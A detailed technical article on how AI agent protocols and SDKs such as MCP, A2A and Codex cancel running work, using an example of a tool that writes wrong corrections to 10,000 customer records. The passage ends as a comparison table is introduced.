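# How AI agent protocols and frameworks cancel running work

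## What has to stop when an agent is cancelled

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a job over many steps. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns text or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool and sends back the result. Cancellation is an attempt to end the job before it finishes. A user may press a stop button because the agent misread an instruction or started changing records it should have left alone.

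When an agent is cancelled, its work is often running in several places. Part of it may be at a model provider, part on a database server and part inside an agent that another company operates. Stopping one part does not by itself stop the others, and whoever cancelled the agent has to find out which parts are still running.

### The layers a stop may have to cross

The central part of an agent is the agent loop, the program that calls the model and runs the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Codex sends an HTTP request to a model service, which streams back its output. If the output contains a tool call (a request to run a function, command or remote service), Codex executes it, appends the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the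 user. A turn runs from the user's input to that message and can include hundreds of tool calls.

| Layer | What runs there | What can outlast a stop one layer up |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | The window or terminal with the stop button | (top layer) |
| Agent loop | The cycle of model calls and tool calls | The loop itself, if closing the window only hides it |
| Model call | Text generation at the model provider | Generation, if the provider does not act on the closed connection |
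| Tool call | The function or command that the model asked for | The function, if the loop merely stops waiting for it |
| Tool server | A separate program, often on another machine, that does the tool's work | Database writes and other requests it has already accepted |
| Subprocess | A command, test run or web server that a tool started | The child process, which can outlive its parent |
| Remote agent | Another agent loop with its own model and tools | Any of the above, out of the caller's sight |

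More than one tool call can be running when an agent is cancelled. In the Agent SDK, which developers use to embed Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in their own software, read-only tools can run at the same time, while tools that change something run one after another. An agent can also start subagents, which run their own loops.

Even an automatic stop takes time to reach all the running work. Developers can set a spending cap in the SDK, and Claude Code (version 2.1.217 or later) stops background subagents once spending reaches it. But the program can only compare spending with the cap after a model response arrives, so the response that reaches the cap still completes. Anthropic advises leaving headroom for that response and for whatever the running subagents spend before they stop.

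### What MCP and A2A are for

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as files, databases and search engines. The application is a host that runs one or more clients, which send requests to the servers that offer the tools (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The current version, 2026-07-28, moved long-running tasks out of the core protocol into an extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

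Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent hand work to another, including an agent that a different company built and runs. Google launched it in April 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Each unit of work is called a task and has a record with its own ID and a status that the calling agent can look up.

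An MCP client knows which tool it called and with what arguments, but A2A is built on the assumption that the remote agent is opaque. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the caller cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The remote agent typically calls MCP servers of its own to do the job, which puts a second stack of layers behind the task ID. The caller cannot directly send a stop to any of those layers.

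### The example

Suppose a company asks its agent to correct 10,000 customer records. The agent loop makes a single call to a tool on an MCP server, and the server writes the corrections to the customer database at 50 records a second, so the whole job would take 200 seconds. Meanwhile, another company's agent is drafting a report on the same records, which the loop delegated to it over A2A.

After 60 seconds the user sees that the corrections are wrong and presses stop. By then the report is half drafted. The server has written 3,000 records and has 7,000 left, which would take another 140 seconds. It spoils another 50 records each second it keeps writing. Cancelling can only help with the remaining 7,000. Restoring the first 3,000 is a separate job, and whoever does it will need to know exactly where the writing stopped.

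### Cooperative cancellation and forced termination

Cooperative cancellation depends on the running code to stop itself. The caller sets a flag or sends a message, and the code has to check for it. Many libraries pass the code a cancellation token, an object it checks for a stop request.

How long the stop takes depends on where the programmer put the checks. If the tool in the example checks its token after every record, it can stop within about a fiftieth of a second. If it writes in batches of 1,000 and checks only between batches, a stop request that arrives just after a batch begins takes almost 20 seconds to take effect. If it never checks, it writes all 10,000 records. Many agent loops likewise check for a stop only at a step boundary, the point between two steps, so a tool call that has already started runs to its end.

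Forced termination ends a process from outside, even if its code doesn't handle cancellation. Linux and macOS provide two signals for this. SIGTERM is a request to exit, and the process can clean up first or ignore it. SIGKILL ends the process without letting it do either.

The blunt form is more certain, but a killed process cannot close its files or report how far it had got, and the processes it started may keep running. The blunt form also works only on machines where the caller has the authority to use it. The user in the example can kill the agent program on a laptop, but not the tool server in a data centre or the other company's agent. Killing the agent program could make the report harder to stop, because the program may hold the only copy of the remote task's ID. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for Google's own A2A service, lists that ID as a required field of a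 cancellation request.

Across a network, the caller can usually do no more than ask the receiver to stop. Cancellation is best-effort in both protocols, meaning the receiver tries to stop but doesn't guarantee success. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation should stop processing, but it may ignore the message if the request "cannot be cancelled". A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* likewise requires only an attempt, which may fail if, for example, the task does not support cancellation at its current stage.

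Both rules are defensible because some operations have no safe stopping point. A server that abandoned a bank transfer between the debit and the credit would do more harm than one that finished it. But this means that when a user cancels, a correctly built server can receive the request and keep working.

### Four events that are easy to confuse

Four things can happen after a user presses the cancel button and before the work ends, and interfaces tend to label all of them "cancelled".

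1. The client sends a cancellation request. At this point the only certain fact is that somebody asked.
2. The receiver acknowledges the request. An acknowledgment shows that the message arrived. Some mechanisms have none at all: MCP's cancellation message is a notification, a kind of message that gets no reply.
3. The status becomes terminal. A record of the work changes to a value such as completed, failed or cancelled, and stays there.
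4. The work halts. No process is still doing it, and no further side effect (a change outside the agent, such as a written record or a sent email) can occur.

Codex uses a separate message for each of the first three. A program that controls Codex sends a `turn/interrupt` request. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a successful request gets an empty reply, and the turn then finishes with the status "interrupted", which is sent in a separate `turn/completed` message. A program that treats the empty reply as the end of the turn therefore acts too early. The empty reply also contains no information about any commands the turn had started.

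Other designs use fewer messages. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, stabilized a general cancellation message in June 2026. The receiver can answer the original request with a valid partial result or a standard "Request Cancelled" error, according to the protocol's *Request cancellation stabilized* (2026). A partial result is useful to someone like the user with the 3,000 records, as long as it includes the count.

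The third and fourth events are the hardest to tell apart because a terminal status seems to mean that the work has stopped. One piece of server code writes the status, while a different piece of code, perhaps on a different machine, does the work. A server could mark the record-update task as cancelled as soon as the request arrives, even though the writing process won't detect the cancellation until its next check. With batches of 1,000, the status would then be wrong for up to 20 seconds. The opposite error happens when a worker process crashes and its task still shows "working" until something updates the status. Confirming that work has halted usually takes evidence from outside the messages exchanged, such as the process list or the database itself.

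### When a cancellation crosses a result

A cancellation can also fail when every component works properly, because the work has already finished but the caller has not yet been notified. Suppose a short tool call has the request ID 123 and a message takes 40 milliseconds to travel in either direction.

| Time | Client | Server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Waiting | Finishes request 123 and sends the result |
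| 10 ms | User presses stop; client sends a cancellation for request 123 | Has nothing left to do |
| 40 ms | Result arrives | |
| 50 ms | | Cancellation arrives for a request that is already complete |

For 30 milliseconds, the client's cancellation and the server's response are both in transit. MCP requires both sides to handle this gracefully. The server may ignore a cancellation for completed work, and the client should ignore a response that arrives after it has cancelled. If both do so, the user sees the request as cancelled even though all its side effects took place, and the client has discarded the only message that would have shown this.

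A cancellation comes too late if the client sends it within one round trip, here 80 milliseconds, of receiving the result. If the client sends it less than 40 milliseconds before the server finishes, it arrives after the work is done. For another 40 milliseconds after the server finishes, the client is still waiting for the result and may try to cancel. This hardly matters for a job that takes 200 seconds. But if a call needs 20 milliseconds of processing, the client waits 100 milliseconds, and a cancellation sent in the last 80 has no effect. An agent that makes many short calls will often run into this race.

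### Three meanings of "interrupt"

Product documentation uses the word "interrupt" for three different situations, and in two of them the work is due to continue.

In coding agents, interrupting means stopping the current turn. Anthropic says that pressing Esc in Claude Code interrupts the model mid-response so that the user can type again. The `turn/interrupt` request in Codex also stops the current turn.

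In LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of connected steps, an interrupt pauses a run without cancelling it. The developer calls `interrupt()` in the code, usually before an action that a person should approve. The library then saves the state of the run and waits indefinitely for an answer. LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, warns that the interrupted step starts again from its beginning when the run resumes. If that step created a record before the pause, it may create a second one afterwards.

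In A2A, a task is "interrupted" when the remote agent needs further input or authorization. Version 1.0 has nine task states, of which two are interrupted and four are terminal. *REST Resource*, part of Google Cloud's A2A reference, labels the state for needed input "an interrupted state" and reserves "terminal" for states such as completed and canceled. By default, the call that hands work to a remote agent returns when the task reaches either kind of state, so a returned call does not mean the task is over.

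An "interrupted" turn in Codex has ended, but an "interrupted" task in A2A is still open. Below, *interrupt* means stopping an agent's current turn, and *paused* describes a run or task that is waiting for a person.

### Three questions for every mechanism

Anyone who has to rely on a cancellation mechanism can put the same three questions to it.

- What does the signal address? It may be one request, one task, a whole turn or an operating-system process. In the example, the record update and the report have separate IDs, and a signal that names one leaves the other running.
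- What reply comes back? Possible answers include silence, an empty message, an updated task record, an error and a partial result.
- What does the reply prove? It may prove only that the request arrived, or that a status has changed. For the user with 7,000 records still at risk, the proof that matters is that the writing has halted.

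## Cancelling an MCP request in progress

When the user in the example presses stop, the agent loop has one MCP request in progress, the tool call that is rewriting 10,000 customer records. The MCP client must signal the server to cancel that call. Under the 2026-07-28 specification, the form of the signal depends on the transport, the channel that carries messages between client and server.

### The signal on each transport

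MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a format in which every request carries an ID. If the tool call had the ID 42, the notification that cancels it would look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/cancelled",
  "params": {
    "requestId": "42",
    "reason": "The corrections are wrong"
  }
}
```

The reason is optional and exists for logs and displays. The message has no field for asking how far the work got.

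A client sends this message only over stdio, the transport used when the server runs as a subprocess of the client. The client writes to the server's standard input and reads from its standard output. All requests share these two streams, so the client must identify which request it wants to stop.

Over Streamable HTTP, the usual transport for remote servers, each request is a separate HTTP POST. The server answers with a single JSON object or with a stream that carries progress messages and then the result. Closing that stream is the cancellation signal. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat the closure as cancellation of that one request, and the client does not need to send `notifications/cancelled` as well. (A2A has the opposite rule: a remote task carries on when the caller's stream closes.)

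The tool server in the example is in a data centre, so the client cancels by closing the stream. But the server cannot distinguish a deliberate closure from an accidental one. If the user's laptop loses its Wi-Fi, the record update is cancelled just as if the user had pressed the stop button. A proxy that closes connections after 60 idle seconds can also cancel the job at 3,000 records if the tool sends nothing for that long. For long-lived streams, the specification encourages servers to keep the connection open by sending an occasional comment line, which clients ignore.

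The client cannot reconnect to a broken stream. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the request is lost and the client has to issue it again with a new ID. If the tool only reads data, repeating the call just takes extra time. If the tool writes data, for example to a customer database, the second call may repeat work that the first already did. If the first call is still running after the disconnect, both calls will write to the database at once.

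### The rules by strength

The Model Context Protocol specification uses "must" for requirements, "should" for rules an implementation follows unless it has a good reason not to, and "may" for free choices. The table groups the specification's cancellation rules, including those on its HTTP transport page, by these three words.

| Strength | Client | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Send `notifications/cancelled` over stdio; name only requests that it issued and believes are still running | Treat a disconnect over HTTP as cancellation; send nothing further for that request over HTTP |
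| Should | Ignore a response that arrives after cancelling; show the user that cancellation was requested | Stop processing; free the resources; send no response |
| May | Restart a timeout when a progress message arrives | Ignore the notification if the request is unknown, already finished or impossible to cancel |

The "must" rules in the table are about messages. The server only "should" stop the work, even over HTTP, where it is expected to stop "as soon as practical". A server could therefore follow every "must" rule and still write all 10,000 records.

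The specification advises applications to show in their user interface that someone has *requested* cancellation, which is the most they can accurately report at that moment.

### What silence can mean

Suppose the same server ran over stdio, the client sent the notification five seconds ago and nothing has come back. Any of these could be the reason:

- The tool stopped, and the server correctly sent no response.
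- The tool has not reached its next check and is still writing.
- The tool never checks. It will write every record, and the server will then throw the result away.
- The server treats this call as impossible to cancel and has ignored the notification.
- The client sent the wrong request ID. Servers should ignore unknown IDs and malformed notifications without reporting an error.

The client sees the same thing in all five cases and can tell that the tool ran to completion only if a late response arrives. This can still happen over stdio, so a client for tools that write data would benefit from logging the response before discarding it. Over HTTP, the client has closed the stream that would have carried the response.

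The Agent Client Protocol, by contrast, provides for a reply to the cancelled request. MCP's extension for long-running tasks has a separate cancellation request, `tasks/cancel`, which also gets a reply.

### Timeouts

A timeout can trigger a cancellation without any action by the user. Model Context Protocol advises setting a timeout on every request. When it expires, the client should cancel the request in the usual way for its transport and stop waiting. SDKs, the libraries that developers use to build clients and servers, should allow a different timeout for each request. A 30-second limit that suits a weather lookup would be too short for the record update, because the server would have written only 1,500 records by then.

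The client may restart the timeout whenever a progress message arrives, since the message implies that work is happening. If the tool reports progress after every 500 records, a message arrives every 10 seconds and a 30-second timeout never expires. But a tool stuck in a loop could also keep reporting progress, so clients should enforce a maximum that progress messages do not extend. With a maximum of 120 seconds, the client would cancel the update after the server had written 6,000 records, even if the job was going well.

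After a timeout, the client can't tell whether the tool has stopped, just as when a user presses a stop button. In version 2 of the Python SDK, the calling code receives an error with code -32001 when a request times out, according to Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide*. The error means that the client stopped waiting. If the agent loop passes the error to the model as an ordinary failure, the model may call the tool again while the first call is still writing.

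### Why a disconnect now counts as cancellation

The previous version of MCP, 2025-11-25, had the opposite rule. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) stated that a connection could drop at any time, so a server should not treat a disconnect as a cancellation. A client that wanted to cancel was supposed to send `notifications/cancelled`, over HTTP as well as stdio. Servers could also make their streams resumable so that a client could reconnect and collect the messages it had missed.

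The change came from SEP-2575, the proposal to make MCP stateless. Under the old design, a client and a server opened a session with a handshake, and every later request had to reach the server instance that held the session. According to the proposal, this made it hard to put MCP servers behind an ordinary load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines. The new design removes the handshake, so any instance can handle any request.

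A separate cancellation message does not fit that design well, because the load balancer could deliver it to an instance that is not running the tool call. A closed stream doesn't have this problem. The proposal's own argument is that each request has its own response stream, so a disconnect is "unambiguous" about which request it cancels.

The proposal therefore removes resumable streams, because a dropped connection cannot both cancel the work and leave it running for the client to resume. Resuming would also require the server to keep a record of each request after its connection failed, which is the kind of state the proposal was meant to remove. Under the proposal, work that has to survive a dropped connection should run as a task instead.

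That trade-off is reasonable for short calls, because work on an abandoned call is wasted and repeating the call takes little effort. It works badly for a 200-second job that changes data, and a developer who runs such a job as an ordinary tool call accepts that a network fault can stop it halfway.

The 2026 version also changed who can cancel. Under the 2025-11-25 version, either side could send `notifications/cancelled`, because servers could also issue requests, for example to ask the user a question. Now a server that needs an answer returns a result listing what it needs, and the client repeats the original request with the answer included. Servers therefore have no requests to cancel, and they send the notification only to end a subscription, a long-lived stream of change notices that a client has opened. If the user presses stop while the client is collecting an answer, no request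 is in progress, and the client can skip the repeat request.

Both sets of rules are in use at the same time. Version 2 of the Python SDK serves the 2026 version and all earlier ones from the same server, according to Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the SDK's published notes. This creates two ways for a client to get cancellation wrong over HTTP:

| Connection uses | Client does only this | Effect under the specification |
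|---|---|---|
| 2025-11-25 | Closes the stream | The server should keep working |
| 2026-07-28 | Sends `notifications/cancelled` | The stream is still open, so the client has not given the required signal |

The second mistake can look like success because the Python SDK now replies to a notification sent this way with the HTTP status 202, "Accepted", which is only an acknowledgment. Before version 2.1.0, released in August 2026, the SDK rejected such notifications with the HTTP error 400.

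### How the signal reaches the tool's code

A server that receives the cancellation signal must then pass it to the function doing the work. The official SDKs do this in different ways, but all of them depend on the function to cooperate.

The C# SDK gives the function a `CancellationToken`, the standard type for signalling cancellation in Microsoft's .NET platform. The developer passes it to each slow operation, such as a delay or a database call, and the operation throws an exception when the token is cancelled. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, if the server runs in stateless mode, the token is tied to the HTTP request and is cancelled when the client disconnects. In stateful mode it is tied to the session, so losing one connection doesn't necessarily cancel it.

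According to Model Context Protocol, the Ruby SDK does not forcibly terminate tool code, so the function has to check for cancellation itself. It can call `cancelled?`, which returns true or false, or `raise_if_cancelled!`, which raises an error if a cancellation has arrived. A function gets access to the cancellation token only if it declares a parameter called `server_context`. Older tools without that parameter still work, but they can't check the token.

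Ruby tools written for earlier protocol versions may also be waiting for the client to answer a request when the cancellation arrives. The SDK can interrupt this wait over HTTP but not over stdio, where the transport's only thread is waiting for input. Over stdio, the tool therefore cannot check for the cancellation until the nested request finishes.

Version 2 of the TypeScript SDK provides an `AbortSignal`, JavaScript's usual cancellation token, as `ctx.mcpReq.signal`. It fires when a cancellation notification arrives or the connection closes. Model Context Protocol's *Logging, progress, and cancellation* demonstrates it with a tool that scans 40 pages at a tenth of a second each and checks the signal before every page. The client cancels after 5 milliseconds, while the tool is scanning the first page, so the tool finishes that page and stops before the second.

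A developer can also pass the signal to `fetch`, JavaScript's function for web requests, so that cancelling the request also stops a download partway through. According to the documentation, no work then continues after the request ends. This is true of downloads, but if the tool has asked another service to change something, cancelling only closes the connection, and that service might still make the change.

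The Python SDK can raise a cancellation error in an `async` function, but only where the code waits with `await`. Since version 2, the SDK has run ordinary functions on a separate worker thread, so the server can read a cancellation while a function is busy. But Python has no safe way to kill a thread from outside, so a loop that doesn't check for cancellation will run to the end.

The SDKs also differ in what they send back after a cancellation. The Ruby and TypeScript SDKs send no response, as the specification recommends. According to its documentation, the C# SDK sends the client a cancellation response when the function's exception propagates. Version 1.27.0 of the Python SDK sent a "Request cancelled" error as soon as the server had processed the notification, so a client could receive it while the tool was still cleaning up.

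### The record update, with and without a check

Suppose the record-update tool uses the TypeScript SDK and writes in batches of 500:

```ts
for (let i = 0; i < records.length; i += 500) {
  if (ctx.mcpReq.signal.aborted) {
    console.error(`Stopped after ${i} records`);
    break;
  }
  await writeBatch(records.slice(i, i + 500));
}
```

At 50 records a second, each batch of 500 takes 10 seconds. The user presses stop at 60 seconds, just as the sixth batch ends and the server has written 3,000 records. The cancellation signal takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. By then the tool has already checked for a cancellation, found none and written the first 10 records of the seventh batch. It writes the other 490, checks again at 70 seconds and stops at 3,500 records. The server has therefore written 500 records after the user pressed stop, but the cancellation prevents it from writing the remaining 6,500.

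| When the tool checks | Records written in total | Written after the stop | Time from stop to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every record | 3,010 | 10 | 0.2 seconds |
| After every 500 records | 3,500 | 500 | 10 seconds |
| Never | 10,000 | 7,000 | 140 seconds |

More generally, suppose the tool writes *r* records a second and checks for cancellation after every *b* records, and the signal takes *d* seconds to arrive. The tool then writes between *r* × *d* and *r* × *d* + *b* records after the stop. Here that is between 10 and 510, depending on where in a batch the signal arrives. A developer who wants no more than 100 records written after the stop could use batches of 90. A faster network would hardly help, since the delay accounts for only 10 of the records.

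The tool logs the count because the TypeScript SDK discards whatever a cancelled function returns, so the client would never receive the number 3,500 in a response. If the tool didn't record the count somewhere, whoever restores the records would have to work it out from the database.

### Where the signal gets lost

The "never" row of the table also applies to a tool that checks for cancellation correctly if the signal doesn't reach it. Developers have documented this failure at several points on the way to the tool.

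The client may not send a cancellation notification when a user cancels a request. In October 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor, version 1.7.54, reported that pressing Cancel during a tool call sent no notification to the MCP server, and the tool kept running in the background. The forum post, *Cursor doesn't send MCP cancellation notifications when user clicks cancel button*, includes a test that also works for later versions and other clients, which is to start a tool that takes at least 30 seconds, press Cancel and check whether the server is still running it.

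When a program cancels a call through the Ruby SDK's client, the client raises a `CancelledError` in the calling thread and sends `notifications/cancelled`. On a connection that uses the 2026 version, the notification cannot reach the request it names. The SDK does not stop the thread that is waiting for the server's answer, and, according to Model Context Protocol, "the server runs the request to completion". In the example, the agent would report the update as cancelled while the server wrote the remaining 7,000 records. The SDK's documentation describes this problem but lists no fix.

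A similar fault can occur on the server. The TypeScript edition of FastMCP, the software company Prefect's framework for building MCP servers, includes a component that listens for `notifications/cancelled` and aborts the matching function. Under the 2026 rules, no such notification arrives over HTTP. Prefect's *CancellationMiddleware* lists this as a known gap. The client learns that the call was cancelled, but the function keeps running to completion. The underlying SDK already offers a signal that covers both cases, `ctx.mcpReq.signal`. Prefect has not yet connected the component to it, but lists this as follow-up work. Cancellation works over stdio and on older connections.

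In version 1.27.0 of the Python SDK, a cancellation could crash the whole server if it arrived after a tool had finished but before the SDK had sent the result. According to the bug report *AssertionError*, the SDK marks the request as answered and sends the "Request cancelled" error. It then tries to send the tool's result as well, and crashes because the request is already marked as answered. This breaks the specification's rule on such races. The reporter's server was running several long jobs for background agents over stdio, and all of them ended when one user cancelled one operation.

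The 1.x line of the SDK reached version 1.30.0 in September 2026. Releasebot lists no fix for the crash under that version or 1.29.1, so it is worth testing 1.x servers for it by cancelling calls just as they finish.

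## Cancelling a long-running MCP task

The Tasks extension lets an MCP server answer a slow tool call, such as the record update, without holding a connection open. The server returns a task handle with an ID that the client can use to check on the work later. The work can continue after the connection closes, and the client cancels it by sending a `tasks/cancel` request with that ID.

Tasks first appeared as an experimental feature of protocol version 2025-11-25. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), also known as SEP-2663, proposed the extension that replaced that feature, which works with protocol version 2026-07-28. The proposal has Final status, and Model Context Protocol merged it on 15 May 2026. In July the extension's repository still had an experimental label and no releases, according to *background tasks*, a design note for the Python edition of FastMCP. Under the rules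 in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, an extension gets fixed, dated revisions only once it reaches the Stable stage. Tasks advertises no revision, so it counts as the initial revision under those rules.

### Why a tool call returns a handle

Before tasks existed, developers often split a slow tool into separate tools that started the job, checked its status and fetched the result, which left the model to do the polling. *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), the proposal that introduced the feature (SEP-1686), lists the problems Amazon had seen with this approach. In one team's system, the model made up job names if it had not listed the jobs first. In a research tool, the agent checked once, said it was waiting and ended its turn. With a task, the client program does the polling and the model can do other work.

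The server decides whether a call becomes a task. The client declares in each request that it can handle tasks, but it can't request or refuse one. For example, a server might return an ordinary result when correcting 20 records and a task handle when correcting 10,000. If the client hasn't declared support, the server must either run the call as an ordinary request or return an error.

A client therefore doesn't know which kind of cancellation applies until the reply arrives. Before then, it can cancel only the request, as it would any other. The server must store the task before it returns the handle, so if the connection fails between those two steps, the task exists but the client has no ID for it. Bansal and Chang had wanted clients to generate the IDs, partly so that a client could safely retry after a lost reply, but in the published version the server generates them.

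The client cannot look the task up either. The 2026 design removed `tasks/list`, because a server without sessions often cannot determine which tasks belong to which caller. A well-designed server would cancel any task whose handle it failed to deliver, but the extension's cancellation rules cover only `tasks/cancel`.

### The five statuses

The client reads a task's status by sending `tasks/get`. The last three statuses in the table are terminal.

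| Status | Meaning | What it tells a client that has asked to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The request is in progress | The server has not acted on the cancellation, or never will |
| `input_required` | The server needs an answer from the client | The task has paused and is still open |
| `completed` | The tool returned a result, which may be an error | The tool finished or gave up early; the result may show which |
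| `failed` | A protocol error ended the request, or the task's lifetime ran out | The work may have stopped partway, or may still be running |
| `cancelled` | The server has recorded a cancellation | The work may or may not have halted |

"Completed" is broader than it looks. If the record-update tool notices the cancellation, stops at 3,500 records and returns an error containing that number, the server can properly report the task as completed. A client that takes "completed" to mean that all 10,000 records have changed would be wrong, so it has to read the result. (Under the 2025-11-25 rules, a tool error made the task "failed".)

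A cancelled task has no result field, so the only standard place to report how much was written before it stopped is `statusMessage`, an optional line of text that can accompany any status. A server developer who wants the user to have that count should put it there.

### Sending the cancellation

The `tasks/cancel` request contains the task ID and has no field for a reason. Over HTTP, the client must also copy the ID into the `Mcp-Name` header, which a load balancer can use to find the server instance that holds the task. Like every task request, it must declare support for the extension. Without this declaration, the server must return error -32021 instead of an acknowledgment. The code was -32003 before the 2026-07-28 version of Model Context Protocol, and some implementations may still use the old number. Clients must not use `notifications/cancelled` to cancel a task.

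If the request succeeds, the server must reply with an empty result. The extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, states, "A server is not obligated to actually stop the work". The server only has to acknowledge the request. The status may stay at "working" afterwards, and the task may end as "completed" if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect.

The server should return an error if it doesn't recognise the task ID, so an acknowledgment normally means that it recognised the ID. The task may already have finished, though, because the extension doesn't require an error in that case.

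### A task that completes after its cancellation

Suppose the record update runs as a task and the tool never checks for cancellation. The job starts at 10:00:00, the client polls every five seconds, and the user presses stop at 10:01:00. This trace uses a shortened task ID and omits each request's metadata.

```jsonc
// 10:01:00, request
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 13, "method": "tasks/cancel",
  "params": { "taskId": "c41d0f7e" } }

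// 10:01:00, reply
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 13,
  "result": { "resultType": "complete" } }

// 10:01:05, request
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 14, "method": "tasks/get",
  "params": { "taskId": "c41d0f7e" } }

// 10:01:05, reply
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 14,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "c41d0f7e",
    "status": "working",
    "statusMessage": "3,250 of 10,000 records written",
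    "createdAt": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T10:01:05Z",
    "ttlMs": 600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 5000 } }

// 10:03:25, reply to the 29th poll since the cancellation
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 42,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "c41d0f7e",
    "status": "completed",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T10:03:20Z",
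    "ttlMs": 600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 5000,
    "result": {
      "content": [
        { "type": "text", "text": "10,000 records corrected" } ],
      "isError": false } } }
```

Every message here follows the rules. The server acknowledged the cancellation at once and then wrote another 7,000 records.

In the acknowledgment, the `resultType` value "complete" means that the reply is an ordinary, whole answer to the request the client just sent. It doesn't mean that the task has ended. All three replies contain this value, including the one that reports the task as still working. Code that decides whether a task has ended should check `status`, which the acknowledgment doesn't contain.

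*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) demonstrates cancellation on a cooperative server. The client cancels a simulated report and receives an empty acknowledgment, and the `tasks/get` that follows returns "cancelled". To test a server that doesn't cooperate, a developer needs a tool that ignores its cancellation token.

### A client that follows the minimum

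The extension allows the client to delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without polling again. A client that did this would have stopped after the second message in the trace and never received the status "working", the count of 3,250 or the final result. If it then displayed "Cancelled", the user would have no reason to suspect that the server was still writing.

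The deletion is hard to undo, because without `tasks/list` the client cannot get the task ID back from the server.

Permission to stop polling makes sense for work that only reads or calculates. If a user abandons a search, nobody needs to know whether the server finished it, and polling would waste resources on both the client and the server. But the same permission covers a tool that changes 10,000 customer records, so the client's developer has to decide when it is safe to stop polling.

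Some client libraries make that decision harder to see. In FastMCP's design, the usual `call_tool` function polls behind the scenes and returns only the finished result, so the task is hidden from the calling program. To cancel a task, the program needs to use an option that returns the task's handle immediately. The official C# SDK has a similar polling function, which can also send a cancellation that no user requested. According to the SDK's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the function sends `tasks/cancel` and raises an exception if a task stays in "input_required" for 60 consecutive polls without a new request for input. With a poll every second, that takes about a minute, and the exception does not show whether the tool stopped.

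### What a careful client does

A client that needs to know how the task ended has to do more than the extension requires:

1. Save the task ID to disk as soon as the handle arrives, so that the client can still cancel and poll after a crash. Some servers treat possession of the ID as permission to use the task, so the client should protect it like a password.
2. After sending `tasks/cancel`, show "cancellation requested" and keep the ID.
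3. Poll with `tasks/get` at the interval the server suggests, until the status is terminal. The server may throttle a client that polls faster.
4. Save the final status together with any result, error or status message.

A client can subscribe to status changes instead of polling. It sends the task IDs in a `subscriptions/listen` request, and the server replies with the IDs it has agreed to report on. The client should keep polling for any others. In practice it will often have to poll for all of them, because version 2 of the C# SDK does not support these notifications yet and FastMCP left them out of the first version of its design.

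The server also sets a lifetime for every task, `ttlMs`, which starts at the task's creation and can be unlimited. Once the lifetime has passed, the server may mark the task as failed and may then delete it, after which `tasks/get` returns an error such as "Task not found". The lifetime applies to the task's record, and no rule requires the process doing the work to stop when the lifetime ends.

If the lifetime in the example were 180 seconds, the server could mark the task as failed at 10:03:00 while the tool still had 1,000 records to write. A client that takes "failed" to mean the tool has stopped may tell the user that it is safe to start restoring records, and the tool would then overwrite records while the user restores them. The client should report the outcome as unknown, and somebody should check the database. If the lifetime is unlimited, the client needs its own deadline after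 which it reports the outcome as unknown.

### The older design

SEP-1686, as Bansal and Chang proposed it in October 2025, had clients cancel a task with the ordinary `notifications/cancelled` message. Because a notification gets no reply, the proposal advised the client to keep polling until the status changed to "cancelled". If that took too long, the client could assume the server had not processed the cancellation.

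The version that Model Context Protocol published a month later had a dedicated `tasks/cancel` request, which returned the task's record. Model Context Protocol (2025) described the reply as "the final task state". The rules for the receiver, usually the server, were:

- It must reject a cancellation for a task that has already ended, with error -32602.
- It should try to stop the work.
- It must change the status to "cancelled" before it replies.

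The server thus had to change the task's status but did not have to stop the work. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) required a cancelled task to stay cancelled "even if execution continues to completion or fails", so work could go on after the status changed. The page's diagram showed the server stopping execution on a "best effort" basis, followed by a client-side note that read "Client receives confirmation". That confirmation covered only the change of status.

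A client could hardly discover the error later. The receiver was allowed to delete a cancelled task immediately. If it kept the record, it had to answer a request for the result with whatever the original call would have returned, but a tool that was still running had not returned anything.

### Why the acknowledgment became empty

The rationale of Model Context Protocol's SEP-2663 explains why a cancellation request does not return the task's record. To return it, the server would have to look up the task's current state. But in many systems a separate worker process decides whether and when to stop, and the outcome is not yet available to the server when it receives the request. FastMCP, for example, has a queue between the server and the workers. The record would also often just repeat what the next `tasks/get` would show. The new design therefore treats cancellation as a signal and uses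 `tasks/get` to report the task's state.

The rationale also justifies the delay between acknowledging a cancellation request and any change in the task's status. Task creation must take effect before the server replies, because otherwise a client that polled too early could not tell a slow task from a lost one. According to the rationale, the delay is acceptable for cancellation because the client can keep polling and its behaviour does not depend on the outcome.

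That holds for a client that is only waiting for a result, but not for the user in the example, who will either restore 3,000 records or wait for the server to finish damaging the other 7,000. The argument also assumes that the client keeps polling, though the same proposal allows clients to stop.

### Comparing the two designs

The table applies both sets of rules to the record update, with the stop at 60 seconds. The right-hand column assumes a server that changes the status only when the tool has stopped.

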